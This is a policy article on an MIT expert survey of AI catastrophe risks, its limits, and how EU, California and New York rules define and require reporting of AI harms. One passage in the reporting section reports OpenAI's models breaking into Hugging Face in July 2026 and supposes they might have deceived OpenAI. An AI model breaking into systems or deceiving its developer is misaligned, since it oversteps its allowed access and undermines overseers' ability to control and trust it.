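Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest expected severity:

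| Risk | Experts in this area | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

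With pragmatic mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance. Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%, though only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

MIT Sloan warns against combining the figures, because the risks overlap and may affect each other. If 18 unrelated risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the same event would count under all 18 risks, the chance could be as low as 10%.

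#### Infrastructure, trust and democracy

The study gives no separate probability for a collapse of infrastructure or democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran it with the University of Queensland, experts had to use the highest severity level that applied in any area. Two experts could therefore both estimate a 20% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks while one imagined a continental blackout and the other an engineered virus.

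The closest evidence comes from a question in which all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by deliberate disinformation and surveillance with 22.1% and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the panel had no dominant worry.

The experts also rated how vulnerable different sectors were and put information, finance and national security at the top. These ratings provide little information about power, water or courts individually, because MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* groups utilities with shops and transport, and courts with fire departments.

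#### How much weight the numbers can bear

The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. They emailed 826 people who were in their database or recommended by participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through a public sign-up form or targeted outreach. About 79% of the sample was from Europe or North America.

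The experts also have no track record as forecasters. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. Saeri and colleagues reply that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but the true figure could then still be 1% where the panel gave 10%.

Averages can also hide disagreement, and these experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. If eight experts say 5% and two say 60%, the average is 16%, which none of them said. The 95% intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for a mistake that most of the experts share.

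The scale also caused problems. One expert, commenting on false information, described losses from scams as far above "the catastrophic $20B level", although the threshold was $100 billion. The levels are inconsistent across areas too. The 2025 Iberian blackout left two countries without power, which matches the scale's example of a catastrophe, but it lasted at most 16 hours and did far less damage than a million deaths would. Saeri and colleagues concede that the areas may not be equivalent.

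The researchers say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite American rules on dam safety. An engineer's estimate for a dam can draw on inspections and past failures, but the panel's figures, as the researchers acknowledge, summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. The figures are a good reason to investigate these risks further, but a weak basis for estimating the size of any of them.

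#### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, reviews published evidence rather than polling experts. It concludes that criminals and state-backed hackers already use general-purpose AI, but does not settle whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It also finds that AI-written material can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. Its chapters on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy, but none is devoted to trust in institutions.

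### What the laws define

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all set rules for advanced AI, but they define harm differently. A voluntary EU code of practice for developers of general-purpose models adds detail to the AI Act.

| Text | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | A risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread at scale and significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole" |
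| EU AI Act | Critical infrastructure | Assets, networks and systems necessary for an essential service, as a 2022 directive defines them |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | An AI incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
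| EU code of practice | Four named systemic risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |

SB 53 also covers the harm only if the model gives expert-level help with one of those weapons, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

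The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law close to California's.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a small AI model that runs a region's pumps fails, and 300,000 people have no water for two days. Nobody dies or falls seriously ill, the pipes are undamaged, and the outage costs businesses $40 million.

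In the other case, the share of people who trust a country's courts falls from 60% to 45% over five years. Judges have begun using AI summaries, lawyers have filed invented citations, and forged recordings have turned up in several trials. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the fall in trust.

| Test | Water outage | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| MIT severity scale | Substantial | Unclear; perhaps substantial, if it undermines a democratic institution |
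| EU serious incident | Probably not, because the water came back | No, though an unfair trial might count by itself |
| EU systemic risk | No, because a small specialised model ran the pumps | Possibly, as harm to society as a whole |
| The EU code's four named risks | No | Only if someone used AI to manipulate the public |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No |

The water outage would become a serious incident in the EU if it caused one death. Even 60 deaths wouldn't bring it under California's law, because the pump model is far too small to be a frontier model. That law regulates the companies that build the most powerful models and was never meant to cover every AI failure.

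The fall in trust could count only under the EU's definition of systemic risk, and a developer would first have to connect it to what its model can do. Courts also don't qualify as critical infrastructure, because the 2022 directive excludes the judiciary from its definition of public administration.

Voluntary guidance goes further than the statutes. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to consider effects on "societal trust or democratic processes" when they look for potentially severe harm. They also list correlated failures and recommend that developers track important risks they can't yet measure.

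### Who must report what

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
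| SB 53 | The frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The large frontier developer | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

An AI system that serves as a safety component in a water supply is high-risk under the EU AI Act. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the company that supplied the system has the main duty to report serious incidents. If the water company notices such an incident first, it has to tell the supplier and the authorities.

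California's reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents", which include any harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as any loss of control that causes death or injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt, so the loss of control alone wouldn't have qualified. The incident might still have qualified if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

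The public can see little of what companies have reported. California exempts the reports from public records requests and will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Until official figures appear, most public counts rely on news stories and voluntary disclosures, so they overrepresent events that journalists notice.

Loss of trust rarely triggers these reporting deadlines, because they run from the day a company learns of an incident. In the invented case, trust in the courts falls by about three points a year. If pollsters ask 1,000 people each year, the difference between two polls has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so a typical yearly fall is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The 15-point fall over five years is clear, but by then there is no particular incident to report or company to report it.

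### Whether the law should cover diffuse harm

The case for doing so rests partly on who bears the harm. The MIT panel rated AI users and people whom AI affects indirectly as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. A developer that slows down to make its model safer takes the loss, while everyone benefits. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action won't be enough and that regulation, liability or compulsory insurance could make developers pay for more of the harm. Existing legal thresholds based on deaths and property damage would not cover even a complete loss of confidence in the courts.

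Opponents object that a duty to prevent harm to "society" or "trust" is so vague that officials could use it against speech they dislike. One of the panel's categories, for example, covers "filter bubbles" that undermine shared reality, but much of what people read in a filter bubble is lawful opinion. In the United States, such rules must also comply with the First Amendment. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much protected speech.

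In 2017, for example, critics of Australia's Robodebt scheme were telling the public that the debts the welfare agency claimed people owed were inaccurate and possibly unlawful, while the government kept the scheme running. Under a duty to protect trust in public bodies, these critics could have counted as the hazard, even though they were right.

That argument is strong against making companies or regulators responsible for the level of trust, but much weaker against rules for checking whether an institution deserves trust. A law could require courts to record when they use AI, publish how often the AI's summaries are wrong, and let outside researchers examine the records. These measures don't require judging anyone's opinions, and they could reveal a problem years before it shows up in polls.
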